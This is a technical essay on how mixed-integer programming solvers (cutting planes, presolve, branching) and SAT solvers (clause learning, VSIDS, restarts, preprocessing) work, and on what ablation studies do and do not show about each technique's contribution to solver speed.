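Let $s_1=24-6x-4y$ be the hours left over and $s_2=6-x-2y$ the boards left over. Neither can be negative, and both are whole numbers whenever $x$ and $y$ are. The simplex method finishes with an equation for each variable that isn't zero in the relaxation's solution. The equation for shelves is

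$$y-\tfrac18 s_1+\tfrac34 s_2=\tfrac32.$$

In the relaxation's solution nothing is left over, so $y$ is 1.5. Now rearrange the equation so that the right side is a whole number plus a fraction:

$$-\tfrac18 s_1-\tfrac14 s_2=(1-y-s_2)+\tfrac12.$$

The left side can't be positive, and the bracket is a whole number in any real plan, so the bracket must be −1 or less. That makes the right side −½ or less, so $\tfrac18 s_1+\tfrac14 s_2\ge\tfrac12$, which means any real plan must leave some hours or boards unused. Substituting the definitions of $s_1$ and $s_2$ gives $x+y\le4$.

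The general version also covers variables that don't have to be whole numbers. Suppose the equation is $\sum a_ix_i+\sum g_jy_j=b$, where the $x_i$ are whole numbers, the $y_j$ can be fractional, and none of them is negative. Let $f_i$ be the fractional part of $a_i$ (what remains after rounding down) and $f_0$ the fractional part of $b$, which must not be zero. The Gomory mixed-integer cut is

$$\sum_{f_i\le f_0}\frac{f_i}{f_0}x_i+\sum_{f_i>f_0}\frac{1-f_i}{1-f_0}x_i+\sum_{g_j\ge0}\frac{g_j}{f_0}y_j-\sum_{g_j<0}\frac{g_j}{1-f_0}y_j\ge1.$$

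Fukasawa derives it with the same kind of rearrangement. The bracket is a whole number, so it is either at least 0 or at most −1. Each case gives an inequality, and taking the larger of the two coefficients for each variable gives a cut that holds in both cases. For the shelves, $f_0$ is ½ and the fractional parts of −1/8 and 3/4 are 7/8 and 3/4. The formula gives $\tfrac14 s_1+\tfrac12 s_2\ge1$, the same cut as before.

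Gomory published this formula in 1960. An earlier cut, from 1958, applied only when every variable had to be a whole number, and it was weaker even on those problems. In the workshop example, the 1958 cut is $6x+5y\le25$, which lowers the bound from 21 to 20⅔ but leaves a fractional solution.

### Why researchers ignored Gomory cuts for thirty years

Gomory originally used cuts without branching. He added a cut, solved the relaxation again, and repeated this until the solution was in whole numbers. *The Ongoing Story of Gomory Cuts* (Cornuéjols, 2012) describes how the first program ran at night on a machine that held only 120 instructions. It reliably solved problems with four or five variables, but larger problems were unpredictable, and some finished quickly while others went on and on.

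Fukasawa cites a simple mixed-integer problem on which this process never finishes, even if the solver adds every possible Gomory mixed-integer cut in each round. Deciding whether any such cut can remove a given fractional solution is also NP-complete if the solver may combine the constraints in any way.

Textbooks from the 1980s dismissed Gomory cuts as impractical, but according to Cornuéjols they had very little evidence. Gomory had noted in 1963 that hardly anyone had tested the mixed-integer cuts on a computer, and this was still true thirty years later. In 1993 Cornuéjols persuaded Sebastian Ceria, then a PhD student, to try them inside branch-and-bound. The combination solved 86 percent of the MIPLIB instances they tested, compared with 55 percent for branch-and-bound alone. One referee was so suspicious of the results that he asked to see the code, and the paper didn't appear until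 1996.

Cornuéjols gives three reasons why Gomory cuts now worked, though the formula hadn't changed since 1960. The new program added all the cuts from the solved relaxation at once, where Gomory had added one at a time. It used branching to finish solving the problem when cuts stopped helping. And LP codes had become more stable, which matters because Gomory cuts are sensitive to rounding errors. A computer stores fractions with limited precision, and a small error in a coefficient can produce a cut that removes the true optimum. Solvers take precautions against this, but Cornuéjols wrote in 2012 that they still occasionally lost the best solution.

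### Cuts for particular kinds of constraint

Mixed-integer rounding (MIR) cuts apply the same idea to other combinations of constraints. Suppose a company must ship at least 2.5 truckloads, using $x$ whole trucks of its own and sending $y$ truckloads by courier, so that $x+y\ge2.5$. The relaxation allows two and a half trucks and no courier. The MIR cut is $x+2y\ge3$. Three trucks satisfy it without a courier. With two trucks, the courier must carry at least half a load, so $2y$ is at least 1 and the cut holds. Two and a half trucks with no courier violate it. If the shipment is $b$ truckloads and $f$ is the fractional part of $b$, the cut is $x+y/f\ge\lceil b\rceil$, where $\lceil b\rceil$ means $b$ rounded up.

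Fukasawa shows that when no variable can be negative, every MIR cut can also be derived as a Gomory mixed-integer cut, and vice versa. Solvers still treat them as two types because they start from different equations. Gomory cuts come from the solved relaxation, while MIR cuts usually come from combinations of the model's own constraints. Cornuéjols cites experiments in which choosing the equations well made the relaxation much tighter, but finding good ones quickly was still an open problem in 2012.

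Knapsack cover cuts apply to constraints that limit the total weight of a set of items. Slides from Gurobi (2022) contain a good example, with four yes-or-no variables:

$$10b_1+5b_2+10b_3+11b_4\le23.$$

The three lightest items weigh 25 together, so no three items fit, which gives the new constraint $b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4\le2$. Items 1 and 3 plus three fifths of item 2 weigh exactly 23, so this fractional choice satisfies the original constraint, but it adds up to 2.6 items and violates the new one. In general, if a group of items is too heavy to fit, at least one of them must be left out.

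Flow cover cuts apply to models where goods can move only through something that has to be opened first. Suppose two warehouses can each ship up to 10 units to a customer who accepts at most 12. If either warehouse is closed, total shipments can't exceed 10, which is 2 less than the customer would accept. The cut therefore limits total shipments to 12 minus 2 for each closed warehouse. Without it, the relaxation would allow a solution that opens the first warehouse fully and a fifth of the second, and ships all 12 units. The cut allows only 10.4 units in that case, because four fifths of a warehouse is closed.

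### How presolve works

Presolve rewrites the model before the solver solves the first LP. Solvers also repeat the faster steps on individual subproblems during the search, which is called node presolve.

A common constraint in planning models is that a factory can produce something only if it is open. Let $x$ be the amount produced, and let $b$ be 1 if the factory is open and 0 if it is closed. The modeler needs an upper limit on production and writes $x\le100b$ to be safe. If other constraints already keep $x$ at 10 or below, presolve can change this to $x\le10b$. Both versions allow the same plans when $b$ must be 0 or 1. But in the relaxation, producing 5 units now requires $b$ to be at least 0.5 instead of 0.05. If opening the factory costs 1,000, the relaxation's estimate of that cost rises from 50 to 500.

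This step is called coefficient strengthening. *Multi-Row Presolve Reductions in Mixed Integer Programming* (Achterberg, Bixby and colleagues, 2014) gives the rule for general constraints. Suppose a constraint has the form $w-Mb\le c$, where $b$ is 0 or 1 and $w$ can never exceed $W$. When the factory is open ($b=1$), the limit on $w$ is $c+M$, and no plan can use the part of it above $W$, which is $d=c+M-W$. If $d$ is positive and no larger than $M$, presolve can replace $M$ by $M-d$. In the example, $M$ is 100, $W$ is 10 and $c$ is 0, so $d$ is 90 and the new coefficient is 10.

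The solver uses bound strengthening to find that $x$ can't exceed 10. If another constraint is $2x+3y\le21$ and neither variable can be negative, $x$ is largest when $y$ is 0. It then can't exceed 10.5, or 10 if it must be a whole number. In general, the solver assumes that the other variables take the values that leave the most room. If the smallest possible total of their terms is $L$, and $x_j$ has a positive coefficient $a_j$ in a constraint with upper limit $b$, then $x_j\le(b-L)/a_j$. One new bound often makes another possible, so solvers repeat the calculation.

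The two steps depend on each other here. An upper bound of 10 on $x$ does little for the relaxation by itself, since $2x+3y\le21$ already kept $x$ at 10.5 or below. Coefficient strengthening needs a bound to work.

Several other steps tighten the relaxation or shrink the model:

- Disaggregation splits one constraint into several stronger ones. Suppose a warehouse serves three customers who each take up to 10 units, and the model says that total shipments are at most $30y$, where $y$ is 1 if the warehouse is open. To ship 10 units to a single customer, the relaxation needs to open only a third of the warehouse. Replacing the constraint by three, each saying that one customer's shipments are at most $10y$, makes it open the whole warehouse.
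- Clique merging combines conflicts. If a plan can include at most one of A and B, one of A and C, and one of B and C, it can include at most one of the three. The separate rules allow the relaxation to choose half of each, for a total of 1.5.
- Aggregation uses an equation to eliminate a variable. If $x+y=10$, presolve can replace $y$ by $10-x$ everywhere.
- Probing sets a yes-or-no variable to 0, works out the consequences, and then does the same with 1. If one value leads to a contradiction, the solver fixes the variable at the other. If both values force some second variable to be the same, it can fix that one too.

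Some presolve steps greatly speed up a few models and do nothing for the rest. Bixby gives the example of minimizing $x+y$, where $x$ and $y$ are non-negative whole numbers and $1913x+1867y=3{,}618{,}894$. Arithmetic with remainders shows that $y$ must be 1,009 plus a multiple of 1,913. Substituting $y=1913z+1009$ reduces the equation to $x+1867z=907$. Since $x$ and $z$ can't be negative, $z$ is 0, $x$ is 907 and $y$ is 1,009. Without this step, branch-and-bound explored 1,942 subproblems. On one customer's model, the step cut the solving time from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.05 seconds. However, it affects fewer than 3 percent of models, and its average effect is small.

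The objective in another of Bixby's examples, b_ball, can take only multiples of 0.5, although this isn't explicit in the model. A solver that uses this fact can round its bound to the nearest possible value. The solving time fell from more than 10,000 seconds to 0.01.

Developers have kept finding new presolve steps. Gamrath, Koch and colleagues added three to SCIP in *Progress in presolving for mixed integer programming* (2015). One of them looks for parts of a model that share no constraints and solves them separately. If two such parts need 1,000 subproblems each, solving them separately takes 2,000, while solving them together could take up to a million. The three steps combined almost halved the solving time for a set of supply-chain models. On the MIPLIB problems they affected, the speedup was 20 percent.

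The combined effect can be large. In slides from Gurobi (2017), presolve reduces a model called neos-787933 from 236,376 variables and 1,897 constraints to 126 variables and 41 constraints, and raises the relaxation's bound from 3 to 30. The result for roll3000 is more typical. Presolve removed over half of its constraints and about a quarter of its variables, but raised its bound only from 11,097 to 11,120.

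Gurobi gives some reasons why presolve can do more for a MIP than for an LP. Presolve can round, because some variables in a MIP must be whole numbers. It also has to recover only a solution to the original problem. LP users often want dual values too, which show how much the objective would improve if a constraint were slightly looser, and the need to recover them rules out some changes to the model. Finally, a MIP usually takes much longer to solve than an LP of the same size, so it is worth spending more time on presolve.

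### Branching rules and heuristics

A solver must choose which fractional variable to split on, and a poor choice can double the work without improving the bound. Strong branching tests several candidates by at least partially solving the two LPs that each split would create, then picks the variable that improves the bound most. This usually gives a good choice but takes a lot of computation. Pseudocosts take less computation because they rely on how much earlier splits on the same variable improved the bound. Reliability branching uses strong branching on a variable until the solver has enough data on it, then switches to pseudocosts.

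Heuristics look for good plans without guaranteeing anything. The simplest ones round the relaxation's solution. Diving fixes fractional variables one at a time and solves the LP again after each. RINS fixes every variable that has the same value in the relaxation's solution and the best plan found so far, then searches the much smaller problem that remains.

When a heuristic finds a good solution early, the solver can discard every branch whose bound is worse. But the solution doesn't improve the bounds, so most of the work of proving optimality may remain. This probably explains why heuristics seem to contribute little in ablation tests, which usually measure the time to prove optimality. Heuristics could help much more if the user stops at an optimality gap of 1 percent.

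### What happens when a solver runs without them

Bixby's 2012 slides report an ablation of CPLEX 6.5, the late-1990s release that first combined most of these techniques. The ablation used 78 models that earlier versions of CPLEX couldn't solve but 6.5 could solve in less than 1,000 seconds. In a 2004 study, Bixby and four colleagues repeated the ablation with a 2002 version of CPLEX on 106 models, and Cornuéjols reproduces their results.

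| Feature | Speedup, 78 models | Speedup, 106 models |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes | 33.3 | 54 |
| Presolve | 7.7 | 11 |
| Variable selection | 2.7 | 3 |
| Node presolve | 1.3 | not listed |
| Heuristics | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Probing during dives | 1.1 | not listed |

Gamrath and colleagues report that Bixby and Rothberg (2007), in *Progress in computational mixed integer programming*, found that solving was about ten times slower without presolve at the start of the search, and that only removing cuts slowed it more.

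The 2004 study also switched off one type of cut at a time. Without Gomory cuts, the solver took 2.5 times as long, even with the other seven types still on. The factor was 1.8 for MIR cuts, 1.4 for knapsack covers, and 1.2 each for flow covers and for implied bounds, which are cuts of the form $x\le10b$ that follow from the rest of the model. Removing any one of the other three types slowed the solver by 4 percent or less.

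More recent tests on larger and less selective collections give smaller factors. Achterberg and Wunderling ran ablations of CPLEX 12.5 on 1,769 models. The largest factor for any presolve feature was 6.06, and the factors for individual types of cut ranged from 1.02 to 1.48.

Achterberg and colleagues tested Gurobi 5.6.3 on a collection of 2,974 models with a limit of 10,000 seconds. With presolve, the solver timed out on 91 models, and without it on 369. Presolve was necessary for solving 289 models in time, but Gurobi could solve 11 others only when presolve was off. Here is the average slowdown without it, with the models grouped by the longer of their two solving times:

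| Longer time was at least | Models | Slowdown without presolve |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 2,930 | 1.58 |
| 1 second | 1,426 | 2.55 |
| 10 seconds | 1,067 | 3.10 |
| 100 seconds | 754 | 3.88 |
| 1,000 seconds | 486 | 4.89 |

(The first row leaves out 44 models on which the two versions disagreed about the best value, which can happen because of rounding errors. It includes models that neither version solved, and the other rows don't.)

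Achterberg and colleagues mostly use the 10-second group. They say that Achterberg and Wunderling got a higher figure for CPLEX because that study switched off node presolve as well. Time-outs also make the 3.10 figure an underestimate for these models.

In a small independent test, reported in the Spaghetti Optimization blog post *The Impact of Preprocessing on the MIPLIB2003*, presolve also helped Gurobi 5.6.2 solve about 10 percent more of 60 models in the same time. Aggressive presolve removed 22.5 percent of the non-zero coefficients, compared with 20.3 percent for standard presolve, but did no better. The average gap on unsolved models was 11.0 percent with aggressive presolve, 9.1 percent with standard presolve, and 13.4 percent with none.

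### How the choice of models inflates the factors

The 78 models in Bixby's test were almost guaranteed to show large effects. CPLEX 6.5 had just gained new cuts and better presolve, and the test included only models that it could solve and earlier versions couldn't. This excluded every model that earlier versions could already solve, including any that the new techniques didn't help or slowed down.

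Suppose cuts make 10 out of 100 models 1,000 times faster and have no effect on the other 90. The geometric mean speedup over all 100 is about 2. If the old solver could already handle the 90, the newly solved models are the 10 that benefited, and their speedup is 1,000. Both figures are correct, but only the first indicates what a typical user can expect.

Estimates of the speedup from presolve range from 1.58 to 11, partly because solvers and definitions of presolve differ. But the Gurobi results show that the choice of models alone can move the figure from 1.58 to 4.89. For models that take a modern solver more than a few seconds, a factor of about 3 to 6 seems reasonable. The estimates of 33 and 54 for cuts are harder to correct, because no comparable figure exists for all cuts together on a less selective collection. I expect a broad test would give a much lower number, though cuts would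 probably still be among the most valuable features.

### When techniques overlap or depend on each other

In the 2004 study, switching off all the cuts together slowed the solver by a factor of 54. The slowdowns from switching off one type at a time multiply to only about 9.8, or 57 percent of the full slowdown on a log scale. Assuming both tests used the same models, the total is smaller because the remaining types of cut partly make up for the missing one.

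We would expect this from the mathematics. Gomory and MIR cuts apply the same rounding argument in two ways, so removing either one leaves the other in place. Presolve and cuts also overlap. The inequality $b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4\le2$ from the knapsack example could be a cover cut, but it can also replace the original constraint, because any two items together weigh at most 21. A solver that makes this replacement during presolve doesn't need the cut later.

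The largest factor for a single type of cut fell from 2.5 in 2002 to 1.48 in CPLEX 12.5, but the test models were different, and the newer solver may have had more types of cut that could substitute for each other. The fall therefore doesn't show that cuts became less important.

Other techniques depend on each other. In the factory example, switching off either bound strengthening or coefficient strengthening removes the whole improvement. Gomory cuts also depended on the rest of the solver. They would have seemed nearly useless in a 1960 test but were extremely useful in the 1993 test, because the later solver also had branching and a better LP code.

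Removing redundant equations from a model can unexpectedly slow a MIP solver, though Gurobi does it for LPs. Achterberg and colleagues found that one method for doing this in MIPs made the solver 5 percent slower on models in the 10-second group and made the search trees larger. They suspect that the equations had been useful for building cuts, and that the solver couldn't always reconstruct them after presolve removed them.

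For small effects, it's often impossible to tell an interaction from noise. Achterberg and colleagues also switched off the presolve methods that look at several constraints at once, together and one by one:

| Presolve feature switched off | Slowdown, 10-second group |
|---|---|
| Bound and coefficient strengthening | 1.17 |
| Clique merging | 1.13 |
| Cancelling non-zero coefficients | 1.05 |
| Detecting parallel constraints | 1.02 |
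| All multi-constraint methods | 1.31 |

The four individual factors multiply to 1.42, more than the 1.31 for the whole group. This could mean that some of the methods depend on each other, but the groups of models also differ slightly from test to test, and chance affects the results. Turning off the detection of parallel constraints made 287 models at least 10 percent slower to solve and 237 at least 10 percent faster. On the hardest 204 models, the solver was 3 percent faster without it. It would take many runs with different random seeds to be confident of a 2 percent effect.

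### Why an ablation isn't a history

The ablation results don't show that solver progress came from a few big ideas. Cuts and presolve have much larger factors than anything else, but each covers many separate inventions. The CPLEX version from 2002 had eight types of cut. Presolve's large gain also divides into mostly small ones when each step is counted separately. Bixby's 2015 slides describe presolve as "numerous small ideas", and the multi-constraint methods, which are several ideas themselves, account for only about 24 percent of Gurobi's presolve factor of 3.10 on a log scale.

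An ablation also measures how much a finished solver depends on a technique, which can differ from how much the technique sped up the solver when developers introduced it. Developers tune the rest of the solver with every feature switched on. If they had never had cuts, they would probably have put more work into branching and chosen different settings, so the solver might have been less than 54 times slower. An ablation today would also miss a technique that made a big difference in 1995 but was later replaced by something better.

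The most important omission from these ablations is linear programming. Researchers can't switch off the LP code and measure the slowdown, because the solver doesn't work without it. To include the large gains in LP algorithms since 1988, they would have to put an LP code from that year into a modern MIP solver, and none of these ablations did that.

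## How does clause learning work, and how much of a SAT solver's speed comes from it?

Clause learning, which stores the reason for each dead end as a new clause, seems to matter more than any other technique in a SAT solver. In *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011) tested the solver MiniSat with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. MiniSat succeeded in 9,068 of 10,000 runs with all its techniques on, but in only 4,837 without clause learning. No single speedup factor describes the gain from clause learning, because on some families of problems it grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

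### From a dead end to a new clause

A solver that uses conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) guesses and propagates as DPLL does, but it also records why each variable has its value. Here are four clauses that might be a small part of a large formula:

- (not $x_1$ or $x_2$)
- (not $x_2$ or $x_3$)
- (not $x_2$ or $x_4$)
- (not $x_3$ or not $x_4$)

Suppose the solver first guesses that $y$ is true, where $y$ appears only in other parts of the formula. It then continues as follows.

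1. It guesses that $x_1$ is true. This is the second guess, so $x_1$ and everything that follows from it belong to level 2.
2. Unit propagation makes $x_2$ true by the first clause, and then $x_3$ and $x_4$ by the second and third.
3. The fourth clause needs $x_3$ or $x_4$ to be false, so there is a conflict.
4. The solver looks at its record of reasons, called the implication graph. This has an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$, arrows from $x_2$ to $x_3$ and $x_4$, and arrows from both of those to the conflict. Every path from the latest guess to the conflict goes through $x_2$, which makes $x_2$ a unique implication point (UIP). The guess $x_1$ is also a UIP, but $x_2$ is the first one we meet when going backwards from the conflict.
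5. The solver combines the violated clause with the clause that forced $x_4$. If $x_4$ is true, (not $x_3$ or not $x_4$) requires $x_3$ to be false. If $x_4$ is false, (not $x_2$ or $x_4$) requires $x_2$ to be false. Either way, (not $x_2$ or not $x_3$) must hold. This kind of step is called resolution. Another resolution step, with (not $x_2$ or $x_3$), leaves just (not $x_2$). The solver stops here because the clause has only one variable from level 2.
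6. The new clause doesn't depend on any guess. The solver therefore jumps back past both $x_1$ and $y$, and sets $x_2$ to false permanently. The first clause then makes $x_1$ false too.

Most learned clauses do depend on earlier guesses. Suppose the fourth clause were (not $x_3$ or not $x_4$ or not $z$), and the solver had guessed that $z$ was true before it guessed $y$. The same steps would give (not $x_2$ or not $z$). The solver would keep $z$, erase $y$ and $x_1$, and set $x_2$ to false.

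The solver could also continue resolving back to the guess, which gives (not $x_1$) in the original example. This clause is weaker, because a solver that had learned only (not $x_1$) could later guess that $x_2$ is true and reach the same conflict. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik explain in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (2008) that stopping at the first UIP also guarantees the longest jump back.

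DPLL would just set $x_1$ to false. If it later had to change $y$, it would try $x_1$ again and repeat the same work. If it guessed 20 unrelated variables before $x_1$, it could meet this conflict under each of their $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations. A real search might not go through all of them, but a CDCL solver that keeps the clause (not $x_2$) meets the conflict only once.

### GRASP

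*GRASP* (Marques Silva and Sakallah, 1996) brought clause learning into SAT solving. AI researchers had already written programs for other constraint problems that jumped back over several guesses and recorded bad combinations. GRASP combined these ideas with unit propagation, so the reason for a conflict could be a forced value, such as $x_2$ in the example, rather than a guess.

Marques Silva and Sakallah compared GRASP with two leading solvers of the time, POSIT and TEGUS, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per problem. In one set of 149 circuit-testing problems, GRASP solved all of them in a total of 126 seconds, while POSIT solved 64 and TEGUS solved 53. On another problem, GRASP took 0.41 seconds, POSIT took 175 and TEGUS took 652. GRASP backtracked 147 times on that problem, and 98 of the backtracks skipped at least one level. The longest jump was 17 levels.

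However, analysing conflicts takes time, and it doesn't always make the solver faster overall. On ten parity problems, GRASP took 9,844 seconds in total and POSIT took 72.

### Faster propagation and better guesses

SAT solvers spend most of their time on unit propagation. GRASP and other early solvers did this by visiting every clause that contained a variable whenever that variable got a value. *Chaff* (Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, 2001) presented a way to skip most of these visits.

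A literal is a variable or its negation, and each entry in a clause is a literal. For each clause, Chaff watches two literals that aren't false. While neither becomes false, the clause can't force a value on any variable, so the solver can ignore it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another literal that isn't false to watch instead. If it can't find one, the other watched literal must be true. In a clause with 100 literals, 98 could become false before the solver had to look at the clause. When the solver jumps back, it doesn't need to update the watched literals.

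Chaff also introduced VSIDS, a new way to choose the next guess. The solver keeps a score for each literal and guesses the literal with the highest score. It raises a literal's score when the literal appears in a new learned clause, and regularly reduces all the scores so that recent conflicts count more than old ones.

These techniques complement each other. Older branching rules relied on knowing which clauses the current guesses already satisfied, but a solver with watched literals doesn't track this. VSIDS doesn't need that information, which Marques-Silva and colleagues give as one reason for its invention. Watched literals also made it fast to jump back after every conflict, whereas GRASP jumped back only when it had to because doing so was slow. *Chaff* reports speedups of one to two orders of magnitude over GRASP and another solver, SATO, on difficult problems, but these are for the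 whole solver rather than any single technique.

### Restarts, clause deletion and preprocessing

A few unlucky guesses early in a search can make it far longer. In 1998 Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and Henry Kautz proposed restarting the search from time to time. A CDCL solver loses little by restarting because it keeps its learned clauses and its scores. MiniSat restarts at intervals of 100, 100, 200, 100, 100, 200 and 400 conflicts, and so on. *Evaluating CDCL Restart Schemes* (2019) finds that the best fixed interval depends on the type of problem and on whether it has a solution.

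Many solvers also use phase saving, which first appeared in RSat in 2006. When the solver returns to a variable after jumping back, it first tries the variable's previous value. This way it doesn't have to solve unrelated parts of the problem again.

Learned clauses take up memory and slow down propagation, so solvers must delete some of them. In its 1996 tests, GRASP kept only clauses with at most 20 literals. *Predicting Learnt Clauses Quality in Modern SAT Solvers* (Audemard and Simon, 2009) proposed a better measure, literal block distance (LBD), which is the number of different levels among a clause's literals. The paper's solver, Glucose, deletes clauses with a higher LBD first. It would delete a clause with five literals from five levels (LBD 5) before a longer one with ten literals from two levels (LBD 2). Audemard and Simon reported an order-of-magnitude improvement over the best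 existing solvers.

The most important form of preprocessing is variable elimination. In the example with four clauses, suppose $x_3$ and $x_4$ appear nowhere else in the formula. To eliminate $x_4$, the solver replaces (not $x_2$ or $x_4$) and (not $x_3$ or not $x_4$) with (not $x_2$ or not $x_3$). Eliminating $x_3$ in the same way leaves (not $x_2$), so preprocessing finds the clause that CDCL learned from the conflict without making any guesses.

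Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam used variable elimination in 1960 as a complete method for SAT, but it can produce a huge number of clauses. In 2005, Niklas Eén and Armin Biere published an efficient way to use it for preprocessing. Solvers usually eliminate a variable only if the number of clauses rises slightly or not at all. Like Gomory cuts, elimination became much more useful once solvers had other ways to finish solving the problem.

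Inprocessing applies steps like this during the search. For example, vivification shortens existing clauses. Given a clause ($a$ or $b$ or $c$), the solver temporarily assumes that $a$ is false. If propagation then makes $b$ false, $b$ can be true only when $a$ is true and already satisfies the clause, so the solver can shorten the clause to ($a$ or $c$).

### Turning off techniques in MiniSat

Katebi and colleagues tested MiniSat 2.2.0 on 1,000 problems from 12 fields, including hardware verification, planning and bioinformatics. They made ten versions of each problem, with the variables and clauses in different random orders. Here are the results when they turned off one major technique at a time:

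| Technique turned off | What MiniSat did instead | Runs solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9,068 | |
| Clause learning | Plain backtracking | 4,837 | 4,231 |
| VSIDS | Guessed the most common literal in unsatisfied clauses | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| Watched literals | Kept counts for every clause | 8,409 | 659 |
| Restarts | Never restarted | 8,653 | 415 |

The first result may understate the gain since the 1990s, because MiniSat without clause learning still had two advantages over a DPLL solver from 1995. It analysed each conflict to update its VSIDS scores before discarding the new clause, and it used watched literals.

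Replacing VSIDS with the older rule lost 2,136 runs, but the size of the loss depends on the replacement. When Katebi and colleagues made MiniSat choose every variable at random, it solved 7,325 runs, more than with the older rule and only 1,743 fewer than with VSIDS. The older rule may have done worse partly because it takes much more computation, though it solved 477 runs that random choice couldn't.

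How much each technique helps varies a lot between fields. MiniSat solved all 1,000 circuit-testing runs with clause learning and 965 without it. Turning clause learning off cut the number of solved runs from 2,333 to 762 in hardware model checking, and from 87 to 0 in network configuration. VSIDS mattered even more than clause learning for code-breaking problems, where MiniSat solved 237 runs normally, 52 without clause learning and 22 without VSIDS. On term-rewriting problems, MiniSat did slightly worse with restarts than without them.

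Minor features had much smaller effects. MiniSat solved 175 fewer runs with a different restart schedule, 150 fewer without phase saving, and 71 fewer when it didn't remove redundant literals from learned clauses.

There are reasons to be careful with this ranking. Two of the three researchers had invented GRASP. The researchers also gave more weight to fields where SAT solvers had recently been successful, and those solvers were mostly CDCL solvers. However, they deliberately included enough easy problems for every configuration to solve some, which makes differences look smaller. The gap between clause learning and the rest is so large that it would probably remain with a different choice of problems, but the gap between watched literals and restarts might not.

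### Knuth's uniform solvers

Comparing solvers from different periods mixes the effect of better algorithms with that of better programming. Donald Knuth mostly avoided this problem by writing three SAT solvers in the same style, without hardware-specific tricks. One uses DPLL, another adds look-ahead to DPLL, which tests the consequences of possible guesses before choosing one, and the third uses CDCL. Knuth also wrote a separate preprocessor.

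Fichte and colleagues ran these programs on 200 problems with a limit of 900 seconds, on computers from 1999 and 2019. These are the numbers of problems solved:

| Program | 1999 computer | 1999, with preprocessing | 2019 computer | 2019, with preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 4 | 4 | 45 |
| DPLL with look-ahead | 15 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| CDCL | 31 | 31 | 98 | 104 |

On the 2019 computer, CDCL solved 98 problems and DPLL solved 4, so CDCL's advantage comes from more than better programming. Clause learning isn't the only other cause, since Knuth's CDCL program also has its own branching rule and restarts.

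On the new computer, preprocessing narrowed the gap by letting DPLL solve 41 more problems and CDCL only 6 more. This may be because elimination and clause learning can find the same facts, as they did in the four-clause example. But preprocessing made no difference to DPLL on the old computer, and DPLL on its own oddly solved two fewer problems on the new computer, even though it is faster. I wouldn't rely much on the figure of 45 unless the test is repeated.

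### Why the gain has no fixed size

When a formula has no solution, a solver's search amounts to a proof that none exists. For both DPLL and basic CDCL, this proof consists of resolution steps. A CDCL solver can store a clause and use it many times. A DPLL search corresponds to a tree-like proof, in which each derived clause is used only once, so the search has to derive a clause again each time the proof needs it.

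Suppose a proof has 50 intermediate results, and deriving each one takes one step and uses the previous result twice. The proof takes 50 steps if each result is stored. Without storage, the previous result has to be derived again for each use, so each result takes twice as many steps as the one before, plus one, and the last takes $2^{50}-1$ steps, or more than $10^{15}$.

A different tree-like proof might avoid the repetition, so this doesn't prove that DPLL is worse. But mathematicians have proved that some families of formulas have no short tree-like proof. One family encodes the claim that a finite ordered set has no smallest element. *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks* (Elffers, Giráldez-Cru and colleagues, 2018) reports that these formulas have resolution proofs whose length is proportional to the size of the formula, but that DPLL needs exponential time,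 whatever it guesses.

An exponential gap means that the measured speedup depends on the size of the test problems. Suppose DPLL takes $2^{n/10}$ steps on a problem of size $n$, and CDCL takes $n^2$:

| Problem size | DPLL steps | CDCL steps | Speedup from CDCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 million | 40,000 | 26 |
| 400 | 1.1 trillion | 160,000 | 6.9 million |

All three speedups are correct for these invented solvers. An experimenter could make clause learning appear to slow a solver down or speed it up almost without limit, just by choosing the problem size.

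Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved in 2011 that CDCL can always match the shortest resolution proof to within a polynomial factor. Their proof assumes that the solver makes the right guesses, restarts often and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers may guess wrong and delete most of the clauses they learn, so the result doesn't guarantee that they will do as well. No algorithm can always find short resolution proofs efficiently unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. For some formulas, every resolution proof is exponentially long, so clause learning alone can't solve them quickly.

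### Testing the theory on purpose-built formulas

Clause learning might help because the stored clauses make shorter proofs possible, or because the solver uses the conflicts to decide where to guess next. To find out which matters, Elffers and colleagues modified Glucose so they could change its techniques separately. They tested more than 650 configurations on nine families of formulas with known mathematical properties, using 30 to 50 sizes of formula in each family and a time limit of 5,000 seconds. The experiments took hundreds of years of computing time.

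Turning off clause storage made the solver perform very badly on formulas that have short proofs but no short tree-like proofs, even though it still used its conflicts to guide its guesses. On formulas with short tree-like proofs, the solver without storage sometimes did reasonably well, though still worse than CDCL. These results match the theory's prediction and are good evidence that the exponential gap affects real solvers.

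The experiments also help to explain why other techniques are hard to rank:

- Frequent restarts were crucial for some families, but for one family the solver did well only with restarts completely off. Whether CDCL needs restarts to get the full power of resolution was still an open question in 2018.
- VSIDS has a setting for how quickly it forgets old conflicts. Formulas about partially ordered sets were very easy with fast forgetting and impossible with slow forgetting, while two other families favoured slow forgetting.
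- Choosing clauses to keep by LBD was clearly better than choosing at random. MiniSat's older method, based on how active each clause had recently been, was hardly better than random.
- Keeping more clauses always reduced the number of conflicts, but it eventually made the solver slower because propagation took longer.

Phase saving was often essential too, although it had little effect on the problems that Katebi and colleagues used. Preprocessing made almost no difference, as Elffers and colleagues expected, because their formulas lack the kind of hidden structure that preprocessing recovers. All nine families consist of formulas without solutions, so the experiments did not directly test searches that end by finding a solution.

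### Newer features are harder to separate

The gains from individual features look much smaller in modern solvers. In *Life span of SAT techniques*, Fleury and Kaufmann (2024) turned four features of the solver CaDiCaL on and off, separately and in combination, on the SAT Competition problems from 2009 to 2023, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds. The features were vivification, a more generous limit for variable elimination, a way to shorten clauses during conflict analysis, and the removal of certain unnecessary clauses.

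If we add up the yearly results, the default version, with the first three features on, solved 3,764 of 5,236 problems. The version with all four features off solved 3,753. Turning off only vivification raised the total to 3,776. That version solved 13 fewer problems than the default from the 2019 competition but 7 more from the 2020 one.

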